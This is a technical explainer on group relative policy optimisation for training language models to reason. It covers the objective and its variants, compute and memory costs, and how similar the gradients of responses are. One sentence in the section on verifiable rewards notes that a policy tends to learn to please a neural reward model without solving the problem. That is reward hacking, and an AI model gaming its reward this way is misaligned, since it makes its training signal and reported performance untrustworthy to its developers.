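# Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for language-model reasoning: redundant samples, correlated gradients and the cost of full-sequence backpropagation

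## How does GRPO turn a group of responses into one update?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm used mainly to make large language models better at reasoning. For each training prompt, typically a mathematics or programming problem, the model writes several complete answers. An automatic checker scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make answers scoring above the group's average more likely and those scoring below it less likely. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and it spread after the company used it to train the reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to Wolfe's *GRPO++*, an overview of the many fixes to the original algorithm, most open-source reasoning models are now trained with some version of it.

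GRPO also takes a lot of computation, because the model generates every answer in full and the software then computes gradients for every token of every answer. Whether all of this computation is necessary depends on what each answer and each token adds to the update.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each point it takes the prompt and everything written so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In reinforcement-learning terms the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. One complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a response; papers also call it a rollout, a completion or a trajectory. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens:

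$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.

The reward comes only once the response is complete. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes it: for mathematics the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. The usual score is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. DeepSeek's researchers chose rules of this kind over a neural reward model for reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, a policy tends to find ways of pleasing a neural judge without solving the problem. (GRPO itself works with either. In *DeepSeekMath* a trained reward model did the scoring.)

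Training should raise the expected reward, but no gradient flows back through a checker. The policy-gradient identity gets round this:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$R(y)$ is the reward, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the response's score gradient, the direction in parameter space that makes this response more likely. The baseline $b$ can be any number that does not depend on the sampled response $y$. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the model's probabilities sum to one and the expected score gradient is therefore zero. A good baseline also reduces the noise. With $b$ close to the expected reward, the update raises the log-probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers it for those that did worse.

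### From a learned critic to a group mean

That rule needs an estimate of the expected reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which became the default for language models. PPO gets the estimate from a critic, a second network trained alongside the policy to predict the eventual reward from each point in a response. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory use and computation. It is also hard to train well, because normally only the last token of a response carries a score, but the critic has to be accurate at every token.

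GRPO drops the critic and uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as the baseline. DeepSeek trained the original 7-billion-parameter model with 64 responses per prompt, each at most 1,024 tokens long. The trained model reached 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. A year later, the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per update. The length limit was 32,768 tokens, 32 times the earlier one, and it later doubled. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

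### One training step

A step begins with the generation phase. The software sets aside a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which writes $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to a prompt; $G$ is the group size. The checker returns a reward $R_i$ for each. Then comes the advantage, which measures how far a response stands above or below its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j - \mu)^2}$$

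Suppose $G = 8$ and three responses are correct. The mean $\mu$ is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{3 \times 5}/8$, or 0.484. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The advantages in any group sum to zero because the mean has been subtracted. A correct response gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. With one correct response in eight, that response gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, dividing by $\sigma$ leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. A pair with one success therefore always gets +1 and −1.

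The baseline should not depend on the response being scored, but the group mean includes that response's own reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this is harmless. Subtracting the group mean gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the mean reward of the *other* responses, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up the difference. A single change to the learning rate can't offset dividing by $\sigma$ in the same way, because $\sigma$ varies from prompt to prompt.

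Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive this from two features of the set-up. The only reward comes at the end, so the total future reward is the same at every position, and the whole group shares a single baseline. In a correct response, the step that solved the problem therefore gets an advantage of +1.29, and so do the preamble and any mistakes the model later corrected.

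The update phase follows. Large training runs often sample one big batch and then make several updates from it; in *DeepSeek-R1* the batch is 8,192 responses, split into 16 mini-batches. After the first update the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. GRPO corrects for the drift with an importance ratio for each token,

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

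which is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Each token contributes one term,

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

and training tries to maximise the average of these terms, taken first over the tokens of each response and then over the group:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\right]$$

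The expectation runs over prompts and sampled groups. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ commonly 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the term stops growing and its gradient drops to zero once the token has become 1.2 times as likely. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient drops to zero once the token has become 0.8 times as likely. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token that an update has pushed the wrong way keeps the gradient that would correct it. When the software makes a single update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* has one ratio for the whole response, and in the first reinforcement-learning stage of the R1 model $\varepsilon$ is 10, so the lower limit is −9, which has no effect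 because ratios are always positive.

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Many reasoning recipes set $\beta$ to zero because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway, and dropping the term removes the need to run the reference model.

The software averages over the tokens of each response, then over the responses, and backpropagates. With every ratio at 1 and no KL term, the gradient for one prompt is

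$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \cdot \frac{1}{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Each response adds its signed update (its score gradient multiplied by its advantage), scaled down by its length. For binary rewards Bay and Yearick reduce the sum to something easier to picture. Write $\bar{s}_+$ for the average score gradient of the correct responses and $\bar{s}_-$ for that of the incorrect ones, with the division by length folded in. Then

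$$g = \sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $k$ is the number of correct responses. The whole group comes down to one contrast, right minus wrong, with a multiplier of 0.484 in the example and 0.5 at an even split.

If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero (implementations add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing zero by zero). This zero-signal group gives no policy gradient, even though the model has written eight full responses. Under binary rewards, only a mixed group, with at least one correct and one wrong response, gives a policy gradient.

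### DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO

Three variants serve again and again as baselines in later experiments. Each changes a different part of the objective.

| Method | Advantage | Averaging of token terms | Ratio and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $(R_i-\mu)/\sigma$ | within each response, then over responses | per token, same margin up and down |
| DAPO | $(R_i-\mu)/\sigma$ | over all tokens in the group | per token, 0.2 down and 0.28 up |
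| Dr. GRPO | $R_i-\mu$ | sum over tokens, divided by a fixed constant | per token, same margin up and down |
| GSPO | $(R_i-\mu)/\sigma$ | within each response, then over responses | one ratio per response |

*DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also discards zero-signal groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full. Its wider upper margin gives unlikely tokens more room to rise. With a margin of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. The team added its changes one at a time to plain GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model, raising the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 50. Replacing zero-signal groups, the last change, added 8 of those points, and averaging over all tokens added 1.

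Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removes two divisions from GRPO. One is by the response's length, which gives a wrong answer ten times as long a tenth of the penalty on each token, so training favours longer wrong answers. In the paper's experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, responses kept getting longer after the reward had levelled off under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter incorrect answers.

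Dividing by $\sigma$ shifts weight towards very easy and very hard prompts, but evenly split prompts still get the larger multiplier. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a group with one success in eight has a multiplier of 0.33 under GRPO, against 0.5 for an even split. Under Dr. GRPO, where the multiplier is $\sigma^2$, the figures are 0.11 and 0.25, so the relative gap is wider. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes very easy and very hard prompts as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones. In the group with one success, this is true of the success but not of the seven failures.

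GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which used it for its Qwen3 models. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that a ratio based on a single sampled token is mostly noise, and that the noise builds up over long responses. They instead use the geometric mean of a response's token ratios and clip the response as a whole. When every ratio is 1, GSPO and GRPO are the same algorithm. In their runs, the share of tokens clipped was about a hundred times higher with GSPO than with GRPO, yet GSPO learned faster for the same compute. This is an early hint that many tokens can be dropped from an update without harm. The improvement may not come from the new ratio, however. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on a Qwen3 model of the same size in which removing the importance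 weights and keeping only the whole-response clipping gave almost the same learning curve.

The averaging and normalisation choices perhaps matter less than the number of papers suggests. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, point out that averaging over all tokens is also biased, because wrong answers get more weight if they are longer than right ones. They trained two models on two datasets for 500 steps each, changing only the averaging rule. Neither standard rule was better in every case, and their average accuracy never differed by more than about three percentage points. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found a spread of four points across four variants on a 1-billion-parameter model, with 80 training steps and two random seeds for each variant. That is too few steps to settle much, but a gain of two or three points over "GRPO" in a later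 experiment could easily come from one of these choices.

Recipes published in 2026 combine these parts in different ways. *Glasseek* (2026), on search agents, and *ACLArena* (2026), on agents that learn in several stages, both build on GSPO. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) keeps GRPO's standard deviation and per-response averaging but uses DAPO's uneven clipping. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) also keeps the standard deviation and per-response averaging, uses groups of eight, drops the KL penalty, and adds a floor under very large negative terms. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) averages over all tokens but keeps both the standard deviation and the KL penalty. The recipe for the open model Olmo 3, as Wolfe lists it, departs furthest from the original. It drops the standard deviation and the KL penalty,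 averages over all tokens, raises the upper clip, and replaces zero-signal groups with fresh prompts.

All of these recipes keep the double sum in the objective, which rests on two assumptions. The first, behind the outer sum, is that every sampled response is worth an update. In the example, the fifth wrong answer requires its own full backward pass and has the same advantage, −0.77, as the first four. The second, behind the inner sum, is that every token is worth an update too, although the checker gives only one score for a response that may be thousands of tokens long.

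## Where does the compute in a training step go?

Generating the responses accounts for about a fifth of the arithmetic in a typical GRPO step, but often takes at least half of the running time. A method that trains on fewer of the sampled responses, or on fewer tokens of each, speeds up only the update phase, so it often saves a smaller share of the time than of the arithmetic.

### Operations per token

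The forward pass of a transformer with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about $4N$, because each weight matrix needs two products, one for the gradient of its weights and one for the gradient passed to the previous layer. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures to compare how much compute different training recipes need.

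Each token of a response goes through the model several times in one step:

| Pass | Operations per token | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | $2N$ | writes the token |
| Forward, old policy | $2N$ | denominator of the importance ratio |
| Forward, current policy | $2N$ | numerator of the ratio, and the intermediate values for the backward pass |
| Backward | $4N$ | gradient |
| Forward, reference model | $2N$ | KL penalty, if the recipe has one |

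Without a KL penalty, the total is $10N$ operations per token, of which generation takes $2N$. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a group of eight 8,000-token responses, that is about $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations, four-fifths of them after the responses have been generated.

The old-policy pass recalculates token probabilities that were already calculated during generation, because generation and training usually run on different software. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, and that this mismatch can distort the update. A run that makes only one update per batch can skip the pass because every ratio is then 1. Skipping it reduces the total to $8N$.

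These counts leave out attention, which compares every token with all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. In a standard transformer that represents each token by $d$ numbers, attention over a response of $T$ tokens increases the forward count by a fraction of roughly $T/(12d)$. With $d$ = 4,096, a common width for 8-billion-parameter models, the increase is about a sixth at 8,000 tokens and two-thirds at 32,768, the initial length limit in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

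Measured backpropagation time also grows faster than response length. *StreamBP* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that backpropagation through a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 2.5 seconds for 6,000 tokens and 24.3 seconds for 24,000. One 24,000-token response therefore took more than twice as long as four 6,000-token responses combined.

### Why generation is slow anyway

A model generates tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it, and for each new token the GPU has to read all the parameters from memory again. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model occupies 16 GB. An H100 GPU needs about 5 milliseconds to read that much, but less than 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed of generation, and a 16,000-token response takes well over a minute even when the GPU is generating nothing else.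 In the update phase, all the tokens already exist, so the GPU can process every position in parallel and use each read of the parameters for thousands of tokens.

Batching closes much of the gap, because one read of the parameters can serve many responses generated in parallel. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with eight A100 GPUs and varied the number of responses per GPU. The time per generated token fell 21-fold between 8 and 512 responses, so 64 times as many responses took only about three times as long. The time per token then levelled off.

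Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, found that generation time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four A40 GPUs grew in proportion to batch size above a threshold. Halving the group size should therefore cut generation time by about half for large batches but by much less for small ones.

A few very long responses add a further delay, because in synchronous training the update can't begin until every response in the batch is complete. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied mathematics, code and tasks in which a second model judges the answers. Three-quarters of the responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached the limit of 16,000, 25 to 32 times the median. GPU utilisation peaked near 80% at the start of generation. Each GPU that finished its share then sat idle until the remaining responses were complete.

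Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RollVerify*, give an idea of how much time is spent waiting for responses to finish. When their software paused unfinished responses and resumed them after the update, training an 8-billion-parameter model took 51.6 GPU-days instead of 98.1. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks also fell, from 57.3% to 45.9%, which they attribute to text generated by older versions of the policy.

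RollPacker avoids old text by rescheduling prompts. In most steps it starts a quarter more prompts than it needs, and a quarter more responses to each, and keeps whichever finish first. Prompts that take too long go into a queue for an occasional step with no early cut-off. On code, this alone made training 1.48 times as fast. Together with other changes, such as starting gradient computation on GPUs that would otherwise sit idle, it made training 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as veRL, a widely used open-source framework. Keeping the first eight of ten responses to a prompt favours short ones, so the rescheduling does slightly more than change the order of prompts, which is how Gao and colleagues describe it. RollPacker's accuracy curves still stayed close to those of ordinary synchronous training.

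### Activation memory

Generation needs relatively little memory. The GPU holds the parameters and a cache of attention keys and values, which later tokens need in order to attend to earlier ones. The update phase needs far more. To compute the gradient of a weight matrix, the software multiplies the gradient at the matrix's output by the values that entered the matrix on the forward pass, so it has to keep those values until the backward pass reaches them. This activation memory grows in proportion to the number of responses the GPU processes together and the number of tokens the update covers in each. Models with more or wider layers also need more of it per token. Kim and colleagues calculate that a single 12,000-token response takes 13 GiB in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 35 GiB in a 7-billion-parameter one. Eight such responses at once would take 281 GiB in the larger model, on top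 of 104 GiB for the parameters, gradients and optimiser state. A large data-centre GPU of the kind used in these experiments has 80 GB.

The output layer needs a lot of memory too. For each position it produces a logit, or unnormalised score, for every token in the vocabulary, and Qwen3's vocabulary has about 152,000 entries. At 8,192 positions and four bytes per number, the logits and their gradient take 5 GB each. Luo and colleagues recorded about 14 GB of intermediate values at the memory peak for a 4-billion-parameter model at this length. The logits, their gradient and a lower-precision copy of the logits make up more than 12 GB of that.

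When a batch doesn't fit in memory, the simplest remedy is to update on fewer responses, but this makes the gradient noisier. Gradient accumulation produces the same gradient as the full batch by running the forward and backward passes on a few responses at a time, adding up the gradients, and changing the parameters only at the end. In the profile by Xu and colleagues, updates ran out of memory beyond 32 responses per GPU, while generation time per token was still falling at 512. They report that the gradient accumulation this required slowed training dramatically.

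Some of that slowdown is the extra work of training on more responses. Luo and colleagues found that, for 9,000-token sequences on a single GPU, processing four responses together was only 5% faster per response than processing them one by one, because one long response already keeps the GPU busy. Gradient accumulation slows training more when the responses are short, or when many GPUs have to exchange gradients after every small pass. In one common set-up, splitting a batch into $K$ passes multiplies the data they exchange by about $K$, although the GPUs can exchange some of it while they compute.

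### Measured splits

Many papers put generation at about 70% of a training step. Gao and colleagues found this when training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with groups of eight on 32 H800 GPUs. *Not All Tokens Are Needed* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure in its introduction, but generation took a smaller share of the step in its own GRPO baselines. The share was about 50% with Qwen3-8B (316 of 628 seconds) and 43% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B (124 of 291 seconds).

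Updates can also take more compute than generation, the reverse of the usual split. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained models to call external tools and found that updates took three to five times as much compute as generation. In their multi-turn runs, updates already dominated with four responses per prompt, and the gap widened as they added more.

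| Source | Model and task | Generation | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 72% | 23% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, code | 66% | 21% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | production requests | 49% | not given |
| Gholipour and colleagues | the same, with long reasoning | 58% | not given |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | at least 50% | at most 50% |
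| Sang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 50% | 50% |
| Sang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 43% | 57% |
| Liu and colleagues | tool calling | 17–25% | 75–83% |

The rows measure slightly different things. Gao and colleagues report scoring time separately (5% for mathematics and 13% for code, where the checker has to run programs), while the update figures from Sang and colleagues cover everything except generation. The shares in the tool-calling row come from the three-to-five-fold ratio, so they cover only its two phases.

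Three of these groups (Gao, Sang and Liu and their colleagues) used veRL, so the choice of framework doesn't explain the spread. Response length explains some of it. The two rows from Gholipour and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, where longer reasoning raised generation's share from 49% to 58%. They also cite earlier measurements of 85%, and of more than 90% for very long outputs. Variation in length matters as well as the average. With 32 GPUs waiting for a handful of 16,000-token responses, much of the 72% must have been idle time, which a better scheduler would reduce. Faster generation raises the update's share, so a profile goes out of date as the software improves.

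Tool calling reverses the split between generation and the update because its training samples have long prompts and short outputs. Liu and colleagues turn each step of an interaction into a separate sample, with the interaction so far as the prompt. Suppose this history is 4,000 tokens long and the model writes four outputs of 200 tokens each. If the software caches the history, generation has to process it only once and then write 800 tokens. A standard update runs forward and backward passes over the history again with each output, for a total of 16,800 tokens.

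### The ceiling on savings

These shares set a limit on what a cheaper update can achieve. If the update phase takes a fraction $f$ of a step, and a method cuts it to a fraction $r$ of its former time, the step becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{1 - f(1 - r)}$$

If the update phase takes 30% of a training step's time, halving it shortens the step by 15%, a 1.18-fold speedup. The speedup rises to 1.33-fold if the update phase takes 50%.

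| Update's share of the step | Speedup from halving the update | Speedup if the update took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (mathematics, Gao and colleagues) | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| 50% (Qwen3-8B, Sang and colleagues) | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 57% (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sang and colleagues) | 1.40 | 2.34 |
| 80% (within the tool-calling range) | 1.67 | 5.00 |

In the first profile, training on none of the responses would make each step only 1.3 times as fast, while halving generation time would make it 1.56 times as fast. In the tool-calling profile, reducing training time is a higher priority than reducing generation time.

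The formula applies when the phases run one after the other. Some systems put generation and updates on separate GPUs and run both at once, training on slightly older samples. A step then takes as long as the slower phase, and speeding up the faster one saves no time unless some of its GPUs are moved to the slower one.

It also describes a single step, but a training run has many. Gholipour and colleagues define the total time as the time spent on generation, scoring, the update and copying the new parameters to the generation software, summed over all the steps needed to reach a target accuracy. The number of steps also depends on the method. If leaving out half of the responses makes each step 1.33 times as fast but the model needs a third more steps, the run takes the same time. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compare, only 12 are reported to provide both more efficient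 execution and a reduction in the amount of generation that learning requires.

### Getting the same gradient for less

Several techniques reduce the memory or time an update needs without changing the gradient, apart from rounding. They carry no risk to accuracy, so a fair test of a method that drops responses or tokens should use a baseline that already includes these techniques.

**Activation recomputation**, also called gradient checkpointing, is the oldest and most widely used of these methods. The software stores only the input to each layer during the forward pass, then reruns each layer during the backward pass to recover the rest. This adds $2N$ operations per token to the $6N$ of the forward and backward passes. In timings by Luo and colleagues, recomputation increased backpropagation time at 6,000 tokens from 2.0 to 2.5 seconds. At 9,000 tokens, the run without recomputation exceeded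 the GPU's 80 GB of memory. For GRPO with a group of eight and a 4-billion-parameter model, recomputation raised the maximum length on one GPU from 900 to 8,500 tokens.

Recomputation doesn't reduce the memory needed for the logits, but **chunking the output-layer loss** does. The GRPO objective is a sum over tokens, and each term depends only on the logits at its own position. The software can therefore compute the logits for 100 positions, work out their contribution to the gradient, and discard them before moving on to the next 100. It then holds about 60 MB of logits at a time instead of 5 GB. Chunking adds almost no arithmetic, and it helps most with small models, whose vocabulary is large relative to the rest of the model.

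StreamBP extends the idea to the layers. Within a layer, the output for a stretch of tokens depends on that stretch and on the keys and values of the tokens before it. StreamBP computes the keys and values for the whole response once, then recomputes everything else one stretch at a time and adds each stretch's gradient to a running total. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradients differed from those of standard backpropagation by an average of 0.04%, which is rounding error.

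Luo and colleagues report sequences 2.8 to 5.5 times as long as recomputation alone allows, but they measured this for backpropagation by itself, on one sequence at a time. For GRPO with groups of eight, sequences could be 1.5 to 2.3 times as long. For example, the maximum length rose from 8,500 to 18,200 tokens when training all the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 6,900 to 10,100 for a 14-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

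StreamBP saves less time than memory, so the main reason to use it is to fit responses that would otherwise exceed memory. It was 4% slower than recomputation at 6,000 tokens and 13% faster at 24,000. The speedup comes from skipping comparisons between a token and later tokens, which the standard implementation computes and then masks out. Some attention software already skips them, so the advantage over a well-tuned baseline may be smaller. Using the spare memory for bigger batches cut the time per response by another 8% at 9,000 tokens.

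**Sharing the prompt** removes arithmetic as well as memory. A standard update joins the prompt to each of the $G$ responses and processes it $G$ times. Liu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Grouper*, lay out the prompt once, followed by all the responses, and restrict attention so that each response sees the prompt and itself but not its neighbours. Each token keeps the position number it would have had in its own sequence. The gradients that flow back into the prompt from the different responses add up to what $G$ separate copies would have given. With a prompt of $L_p$ tokens and responses of $L_r$ tokens, the work outside attention shrinks to a fraction

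$$\frac{L_p + G L_r}{G(L_p + L_r)}$$

This fraction approaches $1/G$ when the prompt is much longer than the responses. With a group of eight, a 16,384-token prompt (such as a long document or a video) and 1,024-token responses, the fraction is 0.18, so the update avoids more than four-fifths of the work. Mathematics prompts are typically short. With a 200-token prompt and 4,000-token responses, the fraction is 0.96, and a 4% saving is hardly worth the effort. In the tool-calling example above, with its 4,000-token history and four short outputs, the update would process 4,800 tokens instead of 16,800. The paper supports its formulas with operation counts and memory measurements, not training times.

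Agents that use tools often produce something more tangled than one prompt with several endings. An agent may call several tools at once, hand part of a task to a second agent, or drop its earlier reasoning from the context between turns. Each of these makes the record of a single task branch like a tree, and standard software trains on every path from root to tip as a separate sequence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Training*, show that this repetition is unnecessary. If $K$ paths count equally and $g_t$ of them pass through token $t$, then averaging the loss over the paths is the same as counting each token once with weight $g_t/K$:

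$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t \in p_k} \ell_t = \sum_t \frac{g_t}{K}\,\ell_t$$

Here $p_k$ is the $k$-th path and $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$. The software places the branches one after another, blocks attention between them, and runs each token through the model once.

A large tree may not fit in memory, and cutting it into pieces normally means repeating the shared part in every piece. Wang and colleagues avoid this by storing the keys and values at the cut and passing gradients back across it. In their example, the paths contain 164,000 tokens in total, but only 83,000 when shared tokens are counted once, and the GPU can hold 60,000. Ordinary cutting leaves 102,000 tokens to process, while passing gradients across the cuts leaves 83,000, about half the original total. Their reported speedups of up to 6.2-fold must come from trees with much more repetition. *KAT-Coder Technical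 Report* (2025) describes a closely related scheme for training agents that packs as much of each tree as possible into a batch and rescales the gradients of the shared parts.

Ordinary mathematics training has little of this repetition, because the responses in a group are sampled independently and are certain to share only the prompt. To reduce computation substantially in this setting, a method has to leave out responses or tokens, so it no longer computes the exact GRPO gradient.

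## How similar are the gradients of responses to the same prompt?

Responses to the same prompt that earn the same reward tend to have similar gradients. For pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, one research group found that the gradients were opposed, while another found that they were closely aligned. Much of this apparent disagreement may depend on whether each group multiplied the gradients by the advantage before comparing them, because a negative advantage reverses a gradient's direction.

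### Comparing gradients with billions of entries

The standard measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, whatever their lengths. A similarity figure means little without a baseline, such as the similarity between gradients of responses to different prompts, because even responses to unrelated problems share a language and an answer format. Random directions are a poor baseline because a language model's gradients are never random, and two random directions in 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.00003 of zero, so even 0.01 is far from chance.

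Researchers compare something smaller than the full gradients, which are too large to compare practically. At four bytes per entry, one gradient of a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes up 6 GB, and the gradients for a group of 16 responses take up 96 GB.

One option is to truncate each gradient. *BPPO* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the $K$ entries with the largest absolute values, with $K$ between 10 and 100,000. For a model of this size, even 100,000 entries are only one in 15,000. Each response has its own largest entries, so two truncated gradients can look similar only where they keep the same ones. Truncation also ignores the small entries, which together may make up most of the gradient.

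A random sketch uses every entry of the gradient, multiplying it by a fixed random matrix to shorten it to $r$ numbers. This changes cosines by only about $1/\sqrt{r}$, or 0.01 for $r$ = 10,000. Chen, He and Zhao (2026) do something similar in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*. They attach a randomly initialised LoRA adapter to the model and take gradients only for the adapter's parameters. In LoRA's usual initialisation, one of the two added matrices starts at zero, so its gradient is the gradient of the full weight matrix multiplied by the other, random matrix. They report that, on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the resulting similarities correlate highly with those of the full gradients.

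Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SALT*, use the gradient of the output layer alone. Backpropagation starts there, so this gradient is available before the backward pass reaches the rest of the model. Let $h_t$ be the vector that enters the output layer at position $t$, $p_t$ the predicted probabilities, and $e_t$ a vector with a 1 for the token the model wrote and zeros elsewhere. The output-layer gradient of a response is then

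$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} (e_t - p_t)\,h_t^\top$$

The dot product of two such terms is the dot product of their prediction errors, $e_t - p_t$, times the dot product of their $h_t$ vectors. Two responses therefore have similar gradients when they contain the same tokens in similar contexts. Tokens that the model was almost certain to write contribute little, because their prediction errors are close to zero.

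Chang and colleagues checked this stand-in against other gradients for the same responses:

| Reference gradient | Rank correlation of pairwise cosines | Agreement on sign | Error in participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters (small models) | 0.71 | 82% | 9% |
| An early layer | 0.58 | 75% | 16% |
| A middle layer | 0.64 | 78% | 13% |
| The last layer | 0.79 | 85% | 6% |
| Shuffled responses | 0.02 | 51% | 47% |

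The participation ratio, defined below, measures how many directions a set of gradients occupies. The sign column covers only pairs whose reference gradients are strongly aligned or strongly opposed. For 18% of those pairs, the stand-in gave the opposite sign to the full gradient. The stand-in is accurate enough to find the main directions in a batch, but not to support a claim about one particular pair on its own.

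The stand-in agrees less with the gradients of layers further from the output, so a similarity figure depends partly on which parameters the measurement covers. Saving only the start of a gradient is especially risky because software usually lists the input-embedding table first. In a model of width 4,096, the first million entries of that table cover fewer than 250 vocabulary items. If the model keeps separate input and output tables, these entries are all zero for any text that contains none of those items.

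### Opposed gradients on GSM8K

Zhao and colleagues sampled 16 responses per GSM8K prompt from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at temperatures of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 (a higher temperature makes the responses more varied). They measured the similarity within pairs of correct responses, pairs of incorrect responses, and pairs with one of each. They divided each figure by the average similarity of responses to different prompts.

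At all three temperatures, the ratios were much higher for same-class pairs than for mixed pairs, which had low, negative ratios. When they projected the gradients of 128 responses to a single prompt onto two dimensions, the positions of the points also depended on whether the responses were correct. They conclude that responses of the same class are largely redundant, and their training method updates on one correct and one incorrect response per prompt.

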